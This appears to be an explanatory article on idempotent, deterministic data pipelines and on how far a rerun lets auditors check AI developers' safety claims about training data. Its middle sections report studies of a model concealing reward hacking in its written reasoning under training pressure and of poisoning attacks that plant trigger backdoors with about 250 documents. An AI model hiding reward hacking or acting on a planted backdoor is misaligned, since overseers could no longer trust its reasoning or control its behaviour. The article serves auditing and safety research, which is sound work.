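# Idempotent Pipelines and Auditable AI Datasets: Can a Rerun Reproduce the Data Behind a Safety Claim?

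## What is an idempotent pipeline step?

An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. Pressing an elevator's call button is an everyday example, since presses after the first make no difference. Data engineers call a program that writes to storage idempotent if it leaves the stored data in the same state whether it runs once or many times.

Google's *Data Processing Pipelines* describes the classic data pipeline as a program that reads data, transforms it and writes new data. Engineers chain such programs so that the output of one becomes the input of the next, and a deep pipeline can contain tens or hundreds of them. Each program in the chain is a pipeline step. A pipeline that prepares text for training a language model might have one step that downloads web pages, another that strips out the formatting, and more that remove duplicates and filter out unwanted topics.

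Some public claims by AI developers about the risks of their models depend on data made this way. For instance, a developer may claim that it kept certain documents out of training. An auditor could try to verify this by rerunning the pipeline and comparing the result with the data the developer used. Engineers adopted idempotence to make it safe to restart failed jobs, and it is far from obvious how much it can help an auditor.

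### Why a step runs more than once

The most obvious reason to rerun a pipeline step is that a machine failed partway through the job. Google's engineers write that without a retry, the work is dropped and the results may be wrong, and that a badly written retry can make the problem worse. Apache Airflow, an open-source program for scheduling pipeline steps, can retry a failed step automatically. Its *Best Practices* therefore asks for steps that produce the same outcome on every rerun.

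A step can also run again after succeeding. NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, a tool for preparing AI training data, keeps a list of the sources it has finished. NVIDIA's *Resumable Processing* explains that if the process stops after a step has written its output but before Curator lists the source as finished, the next launch processes that source again. NVIDIA guarantees only that unfinished sources run at least once, and advises users to make the writing step idempotent before they rely on the resume feature.

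Some reruns are deliberate. *Functional Data Engineering*, an essay by Airflow creator Maxime Beauchemin that Data Council reprinted from Beauchemin's blog, describes a case where another company supplied faulty raw data. After importing a corrected version, engineers have to run a backfill, recomputing everything that was computed from the faulty data. A bug in the code also makes a backfill necessary.

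### The definition and a worked example

In mathematics, a function f is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x. Taking the absolute value is idempotent. Applying it to −3 gives 3, and applying it again still gives 3. Adding one is not idempotent, since 3 becomes 4 and then 5.

Let S be the state of storage, meaning the contents of every file and table that a pipeline step can read or write. Running the step T turns S into a new state T(S). The step is idempotent if T(T(S)) = T(S). Google's *Data Processing Pipelines* (the later of two chapters with that title) describes an idempotent mutation as a change to stored data that one can apply several times with the same result. A pipeline made of such changes doesn't need a mechanism to guarantee that each piece of work happens exactly once.

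Suppose a step appends 1,000 documents to a table, one per row, and the machine crashes after 600. Airflow restarts the step from the beginning, and it appends all 1,000. The table now holds 1,600 rows, 600 of them duplicates. The log shows a failure followed by a success, as it would for a retry that created no duplicates.

The step could instead have its own partition, a slice of a table that a program can replace as a whole, such as one day's documents. The step clears its partition and starts writing the 1,000 documents, but crashes after 600. The retry clears the partition, including those 600 rows, and writes all the documents again, so the table holds 1,000 rows.

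A safe retry after a crash requires more than T(T(S)) = T(S), which only compares one complete run with two. If P(S) is the state after the crash, the retry must also satisfy T(P(S)) = T(S), wherever the crash happened. Overwriting a partition meets both conditions. A step that writes a file only if the file is absent meets the first but can fail the second. Two complete runs leave the same file as one, because the second run does nothing. But if the first run crashes after writing 600 of 1,000 documents, the retry skips the work because the file already exists, and the dataset stays 400 documents short. The usual fix is to give the file its final name only when it is complete. Apache Airflow's more general advice is to treat a step like a database transaction and never leave partial results behind.

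Upserting also avoids duplicates, and Apache Airflow recommends it over plain insertion. An upsert updates the row with the same key if one exists and otherwise adds a row, so the retry in the example would end with 1,000 rows. But upserts can leave behind rows from earlier runs, which matters for audits. Suppose a programmer fixes a bug and the corrected step yields only 900 documents. The upsert updates those 900 rows and leaves 100 from the old run. Running the corrected step again changes nothing, so it is idempotent, but the table differs from the one the same step would build from scratch. Beauchemin's stricter rule in the Data Council essay, that a step should always overwrite its whole partition, removes the leftover rows.

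Overwriting a partition makes a step idempotent when two conditions hold. The step must compute its output from inputs that are outside the partition and that it doesn't change, and the same inputs must always give the same output. Suppose the step applies a computation F to inputs I. The first run writes F(I) to the partition. The second run reads the same I and writes F(I) again, so nothing changes. A step that overwrites its partition with a fresh random sample fails the second condition, because each run leaves different data in the partition.

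A pipeline made of idempotent steps may not be idempotent itself. For example, one step might write a table's row count into a report, and the next might remove duplicate rows from the table. Repeating either step by itself changes nothing. But if the table starts with 1,600 rows, 600 of them duplicates, the pipeline reports 1,600 rows on the first run and 1,000 on the second, because the first run removed the duplicates after counting the rows.

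### Idempotent is not the same as deterministic

A deterministic step always gives the same output for the same input, code and environment, including the machine and installed software. Idempotence, by contrast, concerns what is in storage after repeated runs.

Practitioners often confuse idempotence with determinism. Gower, in *Functional Reproducibility*, a talk at a 2025 conference for Python programmers, calls pure functions idempotent because they can be run any number of times with the same result. (A pure function computes its output from its inputs alone and changes nothing else.) But getting the same result each time is determinism. Adding one to a number is a pure function, yet it isn't idempotent in the mathematical sense, since applying it to 3 once gives 4 and applying it twice gives 5. Gower is right as far as storage is concerned, because a pure function leaves storage unchanged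 however many times it runs. A pipeline step, however, has to write something somewhere, and a step that writes can have one property without the other. Google likewise suggests that idempotent mutations let separate executions on the same input always produce the same result, which holds only if the computation behind the mutation is also deterministic. The chapter *Best practices* in an Airflow textbook separates the two properties, with one heading for making tasks idempotent and another for making their results deterministic.

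A step can be idempotent without being deterministic. For example, a step might draw a random sample of documents and write it to a file only if the file doesn't already exist. Later runs leave the file unchanged, so T(T(S)) = T(S) holds whatever the sample was. But if someone deletes the file and runs the step again, it may produce a different sample.

Marin, an open project that trains language models, works on the same principle. According to Marin's *Lazy artifacts*, its software skips any step whose output location already holds a completed record. It also stores a fingerprint of the step's settings. If the settings have since changed, the software logs a warning but still serves the old output until the author gives the step a new version number. Reusing output is sensible when a step takes days of computing, but it also lets a researcher edit a recipe, run the pipeline without an error,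 and end up with data from the old recipe.

A step can also be deterministic without being idempotent. For example, a step that appends the same 1,000 documents on every run is deterministic, but running it twice leaves 2,000 rows instead of 1,000.

### Floating-point rounding and bitwise reproducibility

A bitwise reproducible step outputs exactly the same bits on different hardware as well as on the same machine. This requirement is stricter than determinism, and ordinary arithmetic alone can break it.

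Computers store most decimal fractions as the nearest value that fits in a fixed number of binary digits, a format called floating point. The stored versions of 0.1 and 0.2 are both slightly too large. As *why does 0.1 plus 0.2 equal 0.30000000000000004* (2023) shows, their exact sum falls midway between two values that the format can hold, usually printed as 0.3 and 0.30000000000000004. The rule for ties gives the larger one here, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.5, so 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

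Mike Croucher printed both results in a 2014 discussion under the post *Floating point addition is not associative*, and found that the mathematics program Mathematica treated them as equal. That convention is reasonable for most numerical work, but the two numbers are different in a dataset that must be reproduced byte for byte.

In a large computation, the hardware and software determine how numbers are grouped for addition. A graphics processor (GPU) may split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern specific to that hardware, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a paper on making the training of a model fully auditable, concludes that a run can repeat perfectly on its own GPU and still give a different result from an identical run on another model of GPU. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference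 Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), programs that run neural networks also choose between routines as they run, depending on the features of the chip, and NVIDIA states that no routine in cuDNN, its library for neural networks, guarantees bitwise reproducibility across chip architectures.

Programmers can fix the order of the additions. *Verde* (2025) presents a library that reimplements common machine-learning operations so that they add in the same order on every machine. Older methods can also sum reproducibly in parallel, but they require extra arithmetic.

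Much of a text pipeline avoids this problem because copying, counting and comparing text involve no rounding. The problem arises when a step computes a score. Suppose a filter keeps a document if its score is at most 0.6. With the two sums above as scores, one machine would keep the document and another would drop it, so their datasets would differ by a whole document.

| Step | Idempotent | Deterministic | Bitwise reproducible |
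|---|---|---|---|
| Append the same 1,000 documents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write a random sample if the file is absent | Yes | No | No |
| Overwrite a partition with a fresh random sample | No | No | No |
| Overwrite a partition with scores from a GPU in deterministic mode | Yes, on one machine | Yes | Not in general |
| Overwrite a partition with an exact copy of a fixed input | Yes | Yes | Yes |

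### Snapshots and hashes

A snapshot is a stored copy of data that nobody changes after writing it. Whether a developer has one depends on how they stored the data, not on how the programs behave. A developer with a snapshot of a training dataset can hand over the exact dataset without rerunning anything, even if random steps produced it. However, the snapshot does not show where the records came from or what the developer removed along the way.

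Beauchemin recommends keeping all source data unchanged forever. If the pipeline steps are also deterministic, engineers could in theory recompute an entire data warehouse and arrive at the same state, so they can delete derived tables sooner. When the source belongs to someone else and may change, Gower suggests keeping copies of the data received, or at least hashes of it.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and the same bytes always produce the same characters. Changing any bit changes the hash, for practical purposes. Two parties can therefore check whether datasets of many terabytes match by comparing two short strings. A mismatch doesn't show how much the datasets differ, which could be by one comma or entirely. Moving a record within a file also changes the file's hash.

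The inputs to the hash also matter. NeMo Curator identifies groups of input files by hashing their names and locations, not their contents, and NVIDIA warns that changing a file's contents without changing its name will not trigger reprocessing. Marin's fingerprint hashes a step's settings and the versions of its dependencies. Both hashes are useful for deciding which work to skip, but neither can show that the data are the same. A developer could truthfully report that such a hash matched even though the documents had changed.

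### From algebra to data engineering

The word "idempotent" is much older than the engineering practice. Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, used it in *Linear Associative Algebra*, which he circulated among friends in lithographed copies in 1870. He applied it to an expression that gives itself when squared or raised to a higher power, and took A² = A as the standard case. The name joins the Latin for "same" to "potence," or power. *Mathematical Treasure* (Swetz, 2018) lists "idempotent" among the terms that were then new, and dates the work's publication to 1881 in a journal and 1882 as a book. If A is an operation and multiplying means performing one operation after another, A² = A means that doing A twice is the same as doing it once, which is how engineers use the word.

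Programmers adopted the term for any request that is safe to repeat. Under the rules of the web, for example, a request to delete a page should be idempotent, so that a browser with a bad connection can send it again.

Beauchemin made idempotence part of a general method for data pipelines. The method borrows from functional programming, a style in which programs consist of pure functions and never alter existing data. Each task should be deterministic and idempotent, and should write one partition that other tasks treat as fixed. Beauchemin noted that large companies had already worked in such ways for years. Beauchemin also allowed exceptions. If a table arrives late each day, engineers may prefer to use the latest version available and accept that a later rerun will give slightly different results.

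### What an auditor needs from a rerun

Beauchemin also argued that the bigger the claim someone makes from data, the more scrutiny the process deserves. Claims about the safety of an AI model are big, and auditing them requires a different test from the one an engineer uses. An engineer retrying a job on storage that already holds an earlier result needs T(T(S)) = T(S). An auditor starts with the developer's recorded inputs, an empty disk and quite possibly different machines. If S₀ is that starting state, the auditor needs T_dev(S₀) = T_aud(S₀), where T_dev and T_aud are the step as run on the developer's and the auditor's machines. Idempotence does not guarantee this, because a step that skips its work whenever a file exists is idempotent even if nobody could make the data again.

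An auditor should still want steps that are safe to retry, because otherwise the developer's crashes affect what the dataset contains. The auditor may have a full record of the developer's inputs, code and settings, all of them deterministic, and run the appending step on an identical machine. If that run does not crash, it produces 1,000 documents, but the model trained on 1,600.

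## Which safety claims depend on an exact dataset?

Whether those 600 extra documents matter depends on what the developer claimed. If the claim is that no hazardous text went into training, the duplicates don't affect it, because they add no new text. But the claim could be false if the model trained on even one document that is missing from the auditor's copy.

Developers may also claim that test questions stayed out of the training data, that training neither rewarded nor penalised a model's written reasoning, or that the model refused a certain share of harmful requests. The auditor needs different records to check each claim, and some of those records only have to match roughly.

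### Claims that hazardous text was absent

Developers who claim to have filtered their training data for safety tend to say little about it. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "safety filtering" of the training data in one sentence, without figures. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

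Their own experiment is much better documented, so it gives a good idea of what an auditor would have to match. They trained several language models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions of it. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion were for a final stage called annealing, which used more scientific and instructional text.

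O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, and the final blocklist had 6,178 terms. Their strong filter drops every document that contains two or more of these terms. It removed 8.42% of the web documents, about 34.5 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. A weaker filter sends the flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, and drops only those that score above a threshold.

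WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but associated with knowledge of bioweapons. When the models had to rate each answer separately, the strong filter lowered accuracy on this test from 36.34% to 24.44%, about the level of guessing. When the models saw all four answers together, accuracy fell from 42.97% to 35.37%. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell by less than two points. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

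Models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information that someone put in the prompt. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, later warned that filtering alone cannot make a downloadable model safe, because attackers can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt or through more training. So even a true claim that the training data contained no hazardous information supports only part of a safety argument.

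The claim that a developer applied a particular filter is also easily confused with the claim that no hazardous text remained afterwards. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught about 98% of the hazardous ones. If a corpus held 100,000 such documents and the blocklist did equally well on them, nearly 2,000 would get through. An auditor with the original documents and the term list can rerun the filter to confirm that it was applied, but the rerun can't show whether hazardous text remained, because it would let the same documents through again.

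Even the first claim is uninformative without the filter's settings. O'Brien and colleagues removed 4.96% of the annealing documents with the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, but 2.02% with the threshold at 0.5. The difference is about 2.6 million documents, yet a developer could truthfully call either dataset "filtered".

Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). They scored every document with a classifier and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4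 points). Guessing earns 25%, so the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had above chance, which the researchers describe as a 33% reduction. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant drop.

An auditor who no longer has the original classifier can't just use a better one, since it may pick out different documents. In Chen and colleagues' tests on artificial documents, the most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written instructions. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check after a small classifier. The combined filter slightly raised the weapons score of the resulting model, and they suspected that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Even the original classifier may put a document that scores almost exactly 0.939 on the other side of the cutoff when run on a different machine, for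 the rounding reasons described earlier.

There may be no clean line between hazardous and harmless data for a rerun to reproduce. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* announced joint research on GRAM, a method aimed at dangerous knowledge that models learn alongside useful knowledge. The two companies published the research at a 2026 machine-learning conference. Anthropic cautions that it hasn't tested GRAM at the scale of leading models or applied it to any Claude model. It also says some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor data filtering can separate them cleanly. If that is right, a claim that hazardous data is absent can only be checked against a written rule for which documents count as hazardous.

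### Claims that test questions stayed out of training

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well from memory. A model trained on descriptions of a safety test may also recognise the test and behave well for that reason. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic follows its claim that the model it assessed lacks consistent dangerous goals with a section on contamination of evaluation data.

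The usual check for test questions in the training data is a text search. The developer converts both to a common form, for example by lowercasing everything and stripping punctuation. A program then searches the training data for every run of, say, 13 consecutive words from each question. Shorter runs produce false matches on stock phrases, and longer ones miss lightly edited questions.

OpenAI searched the training data of GPT-3, a language model it described in 2020, for overlaps with the tests used to evaluate it. It found overlaps but, because of a bug, removed only some of them before training. Retraining would have cost too much, so OpenAI scored the model again on only the questions that showed no overlap. A claim based on the intended dataset would have been false, and an auditor who reran a corrected version of the pipeline would have missed the overlaps left in the actual training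 data.

Some tests make the search easier by including a canary string in every file. This is a long random code that no ordinary document would contain by chance. Developers can search their training data for the code and drop any document that contains it. Outsiders can also give a finished model the first half of the code and check whether it produces the rest. If it does, the model was almost certainly trained on a document that contained the code. A failure proves little, because models don't memorise all their training data. Neither check detects copies of the questions that were posted without the code.

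Neither method finds a paraphrase. O'Brien and colleagues faced this problem when they had a language model rewrite scientific papers as lectures, exams and news-style articles to give their classifier more varied examples. They kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the classifier could have trained on another version of a test document, and a search for shared wording might have missed the overlap. Such a search might also miss the papers that WMDP-Bio drew its questions from, and a model can learn an answer from one of those papers without ever seeing the question.

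High scores are weak evidence of a leak. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models only the answer choices from WMDP-Bio, without the questions. Guessing would earn 25%, yet the models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. That looks like memorisation, but one of the models had a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and the test came out in March 2024. Clues in the wording of the answers are a better explanation. (Choosing the longest answer every time earns 46%.)

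Dates can sometimes support a claim that the test questions were kept separate from the training data, even without the dataset, as long as the auditor trusts the cutoff. Otherwise, the auditor needs every document from every stage of training, in a form that a program can search. Document order and duplicates don't matter, but a missing file does because it could contain the test questions.

### Claims about how training treated the model's reasoning

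Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to stop mentioning misbehaviour while continuing to misbehave. A developer who relies on reading the reasoning therefore has to show that training did not penalise the model for what it wrote there.

Google has measured this effect in a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They concern reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions.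 The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was getting more honest. In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. Google describes the run as small and not part of any production model, so an auditor can't use the figures to determine how Google treated Gemini 4 Argon's own reasoning during training.

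Here, an auditor has to check the training configuration: the code that computes the rewards, the settings that determine which parts of the model's output that code receives, and a list of all the runs that contributed to the released model. These have to match exactly, because one wrong setting is enough to make the claim false. A matching dataset would not help much, because two runs could start from the same model and the same tasks, byte for byte, and differ only in whether the program that assigns penalties receives the model's reasoning.

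They also have to come from the run itself. A policy document or an interview shows an auditor only what the developer meant to do, and the developer may not have noticed a wrong setting. Saved reasoning from different points in training is a useful second source because a sudden drop in the use of certain words could prompt an auditor to look for a cause. But the words could also become rarer because the model really had stopped cheating, and an auditor can't determine the cause from the text alone.

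### Claims about a measured rate

Suppose a developer reports that a model refused 97% of harmful requests, and an auditor repeats the test and gets 96.8%. The auditor's result would not show that the developer's claim was false. Measured rates have a margin of error, and small differences in the test usually shift the rate by less than that.

In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien and colleagues report slightly different results in two tables for the same version of WMDP-Bio, which has 868 questions left after the removal of 405 guessable ones. The unfiltered model's accuracy is 42.97% in one table and 43.20% in the other, a difference of two questions. The accuracy of the model with the strong filter is 35.37% in the first table and 34.68% in the second, a difference of six questions. The filtered model gave 66 fewer correct answers than the unfiltered model according to the first table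 and 74 fewer according to the second, so both tables support the same conclusion.

The tolerance covers only small, haphazard differences. Removing the 405 guessable questions lowered the same unfiltered model's score from 52.79% to 43.20%. A developer could change a rate just as much by quietly dropping the questions on which a model did worst. An auditor can therefore accept a few missing test items, but should ask why they are missing.

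Rates also tend to change gradually when the *training* data change. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether someone had corrupted a share ε of the training tokens. They compared the models' perplexity on clean text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

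Δ ≈ C·ε^a

Here C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The damage shrinks towards zero as ε does. If the auditor's copy of a training dataset differs from the developer's by a few documents in a million, a law like this predicts almost no difference in average performance, but those few documents can still matter.

### Why almost the same dataset may not be good enough

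Attackers who poison a training dataset, by planting text in it, often want to create a backdoor rather than change the model's average performance. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the dataset. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control some fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to attack.

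The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each dataset and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

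The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and by the end of training the increases exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

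An auditor's copy that matched 99.999% of the 410 million web documents in *Deep Ignorance* would still differ on about 4,100, over 16 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to create a backdoor. The auditor could retrain the model on that copy, get the same scores on every ordinary test, and not know that the original model had a backdoor. Checking a random sample of the documents would very probably miss 250 poisoned ones too.

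The finding held up in smaller experiments with other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned a chat model, training it further on example requests and replies, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. In the fine-tuning experiment, the number of poisoned examples still determined the outcome when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

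The number 250 may not apply more widely. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may take more documents. The largest model in the study was far smaller than today's leading models. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not assess whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training, and they described earlier findings as inconclusive.

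Later work hasn't settled this either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a subtler attack with no trigger, in which comments planted in public discussions made models prefer one answer over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines the harder question of whether poison from the web can still make an AI agent carry out a harmful action after all the later stages of training.

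A model would not necessarily learn to make a weapon from 250 stray virology papers. Poisoned documents all repeat one association between a trigger and a behaviour, whereas ordinary hazardous texts each contribute a little to a broad body of knowledge. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* probably missed some hazardous documents, and the model still did no better than guessing on the harder version of the test. A copy of the dataset with a few hundred wrong documents may be good enough to test a claim that a model lacks some body of knowledge, but it isn't good enough to test a claim that nobody planted anything in the data.

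### What has to match for each claim

| Claim | What must match | How closely |
|---|---|---|
| The developer applied a certain filter | Source documents, filter code, term list or classifier, and threshold | The filter must keep exactly the same documents, in any order |
| No hazardous or planted text remained | Every document the model trained on | No document may be missing from the auditor's copy; order and duplicates don't matter |
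| Test questions stayed out of training | Every document from every stage of training, and the test questions | No document may be missing; small differences in formatting are fine if the search ignores them |
| Training put no pressure on the written reasoning | Reward code, settings and the list of runs, as well as saved reasoning | Code and settings exactly; a sample of the reasoning is enough as a cross-check |
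| The model refused a certain share of harmful requests | The model, test items, prompts and scoring rules | Closely enough that the rate stays within its margin of error, with no selective gaps |

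## How is a pipeline built so that a rerun gives the same dataset?

To check that a developer applied a particular filter, an auditor has to rerun it and get exactly the same documents. This works only if the developer designed the pipeline to give the same output on every run. The usual design rules each remove one cause of differences between runs, and most are older than language models.

### Keep the inputs fixed

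A pipeline that downloads web pages can't repeat its first step exactly, because websites change and disappear. Engineers therefore download the pages once, save them as a snapshot, and make every later step read the snapshot. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, warn that earlier versions of a data source may become inaccessible over time. They report that FineWeb, a public dataset of filtered web text, contains up to 15 trillion tokens, or 44 terabytes. A large developer can easily afford to keep a copy of that, though the raw pages behind it take up far more space. An auditor who starts from the snapshot still has to trust that the developer saved what the websites served.

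The smaller inputs are easier to forget. A filter also reads a list of terms or a classifier's weights, and if it always reads the latest version, a rerun next year will filter this year's pages with next year's version. In the Data Council essay, Beauchemin recommends saving a full copy of such reference tables on every run. The copies are mostly identical, but they are usually tiny compared with the main data.

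Late data can also change a finished partition. Suppose a pipeline files pages by publication date, and in May it receives a page published in March. If it adds the page to the March partition, that partition no longer matches what a model trained on in April. Beauchemin's solution is to file records by the date the pipeline processed them, so the late page goes into the May partition and the March partition stays the same.

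### Give each partition one owner and publish it in one move

Overwriting a whole partition removes whatever an earlier run left there, but if two steps write to the same partition, the result depends on which finishes last. DataTrove, Hugging Face's library for processing web text, divides a job into numbered tasks and normally puts each task's number in the name of its output file. Its documentation warns that if a programmer leaves the number out, different tasks may write to the same file.

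If only one run writes each partition, an auditor can also use a suspicious record's partition to identify the run that made it. Tracing gets much harder if each partition is computed from the one before. Beauchemin points out that after three years of daily runs, such a chain is more than a thousand partitions deep, and engineers can't recompute those partitions in parallel.

Even a correct step can cause errors if another program reads its output before it is complete. The step should therefore write to a temporary location and publish the finished output with an atomic operation, which happens either completely or not at all. Renaming a file is atomic on an ordinary file system.

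Dean and Ghemawat (2004), in *MapReduce*, built a guarantee on this. MapReduce was Google's system for spreading a computation over thousands of machines. Map tasks each process a slice of the input, and reduce tasks collect the results that belong together and write the output files. When a machine fails, MapReduce runs its tasks again elsewhere. Near the end of a job it also starts second copies of tasks that are still running, in case a slow machine is holding everything up, so the same task may run twice even if nothing fails. (A large sorting job took 44% longer without the second copies.)

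Dean and Ghemawat guarantee that if the map and reduce functions are deterministic, the output is the same as that of a sequential run of the whole program without failures. Each task writes to private temporary files. When a map task finishes, a coordinating program records the names of the task's files and ignores later reports from other copies of that task. When a reduce task finishes, it atomically renames its file to the final name. If two copies of a reduce task finish, both rename their files, but the final file contains data from only one of them.

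If the functions are not deterministic, the guarantee is weaker. Each output file still matches what some sequential run could have produced, but two files may match different runs. Lecture notes from the University of Washington call the result a blend of sequential executions and mention timestamps and counters as causes.

Such a blend could make a safety claim false even if no auditor reruns the pipeline. Suppose a map task randomly sends 90% of its documents to the training set and the rest to a test set, and two reduce tasks write the two sets. The first reduce task reads its share and writes the training set, but the machine holding the map output fails before the second can read its share. MapReduce repeats the map task, which draws new random numbers, and the second reduce task writes the test set from the new output. Because the draws are independent, about 90% of the documents that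 this map task sent to the test set are also in the training set. Checking either file alone would not reveal the overlap, since both are about the right size and look normal.

### Pin the code and the software around it

Pinning a program means recording which version ran, so that a rerun can use the same one. For the pipeline's own code, the record is usually the identifier of a commit, a saved state in a version-control system such as Git. The libraries need pinning too, because an update to a library that strips formatting from web pages could change the text of millions of documents. Engineers often pack the program, its libraries and the supporting system files into a container image that other machines can run. The safest way to identify an image is by its hash, because someone can later attach a name such as "latest" to a different image.

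Even projects that care about reproducibility can leave library versions unpinned. *Executor framework*, a document from the open language-model project Marin, describes how the project ran its pipelines until mid-2026. It shows a step that installs an extra package by name, without a version number. Such a request normally installs the newest version available that day.

Running old data through new code is a related mistake. Beauchemin's example is a tax rule that takes effect in 2018. If a programmer replaces the old rule in the code, a colleague who later recomputes 2017 will unknowingly apply the new rule. Beauchemin would keep both rules in the code, each with the dates it applies to. An auditor who wants to repeat a particular run can instead use the commit that run used.

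If a step sends documents to another company's language model for rewriting, the developer can't pin that model and has to save its answers. DataTrove can store each finished answer under a hash of the request, so a retry reuses the answer instead of sending the request again. A rebuild without the stored answers would probably produce different text, so an audit needs a snapshot of them along with the other inputs.

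### Tie random draws to records

Pipelines use random numbers to take samples, split datasets and shuffle documents. Programs usually get these numbers from a generator that turns a starting value, called a seed, into a fixed sequence and returns the next number on each request. The same seed gives the same sequence, but the number each document gets depends on how many requests came before it. Removing one document shifts the numbers for all the later ones. Dividing the work among more or fewer machines can also change which document gets which number.

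The alternative is to compute each record's number from the seed and the record's own ID:

u = H(seed, ID) / 2²⁵⁶

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, whose output can be read as a whole number from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1. The result u lies between 0 and 1 and works as well as a random number for sampling. To sample about half the records, the step keeps those with u below 0.5. A record gets the same u on any machine, in any processing order, and after any number of crashes.

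The *deterministic data* module in Google's CLU library uses a partial version of this. Each machine starts with its own seed, from which the module derives a new random key for every batch of records. Code that prepares the records can use the key without knowing what happened in earlier batches. But the random draws for a record still depend on its batch and machine, so a rerun with a different batch size may give different results.

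Record-keyed draws also require IDs that stay the same when someone rebuilds the data. CuratorKIT (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a library for preparing fine-tuning data, gives each record a random ID (a UUID4). The ID stays with the record through the pipeline, but a rebuild would assign new IDs and change any draws computed from them. A hash of the record's source address and text would be a better basis for the draws.

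### Sort before any step that depends on order

When many machines work in parallel, their results arrive in an order that varies from run to run. The order doesn't affect which documents pass a filter that checks each one separately, but it can change the result of a step that numbers the records, keeps only the first million, or keeps only the first of several near-duplicates. Sorting the records by a fixed key before such a step removes the variation, provided that no two records share a key, since the sort may leave tied records in either order.

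A program can also read files in a repeatable order without sorting anything. TensorFlow's *TFDS and determinism* describes a library that, by default, reads several files at once for speed. In an image dataset, it reads 16 records from one file and then jumps to record 1,251 in the next. The order is the same every time, but it depends on how the records are divided into files, so an auditor would need the same files as well as the same records.

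*Scaling Up Models and Data with t5x and seqio* (Roberts, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google fixed the order in which a model sees its training data. Before training, a separate job in the seqio library processes all the examples, shuffles them, numbers them and writes them to files. Example i goes into file i mod n, where n is the number of files, so with four files, example 10 goes into file 2. Groups of machines can then each read their own files from start to finish and together reproduce the shuffled order.

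This lets engineers stop training and resume from any point without repeating data. Roberts and colleagues also used it to skip batches that made training unstable. An auditor would need a log of the skipped batches, because the stored files include examples that the model never saw. By 2022, more than 1,000 people at Google were using seqio and its companion library t5x, some to train the company's largest language models. The package's page lists Google's *seqio 0.0.20* (2025) as the latest release.

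### A small pipeline with a crash

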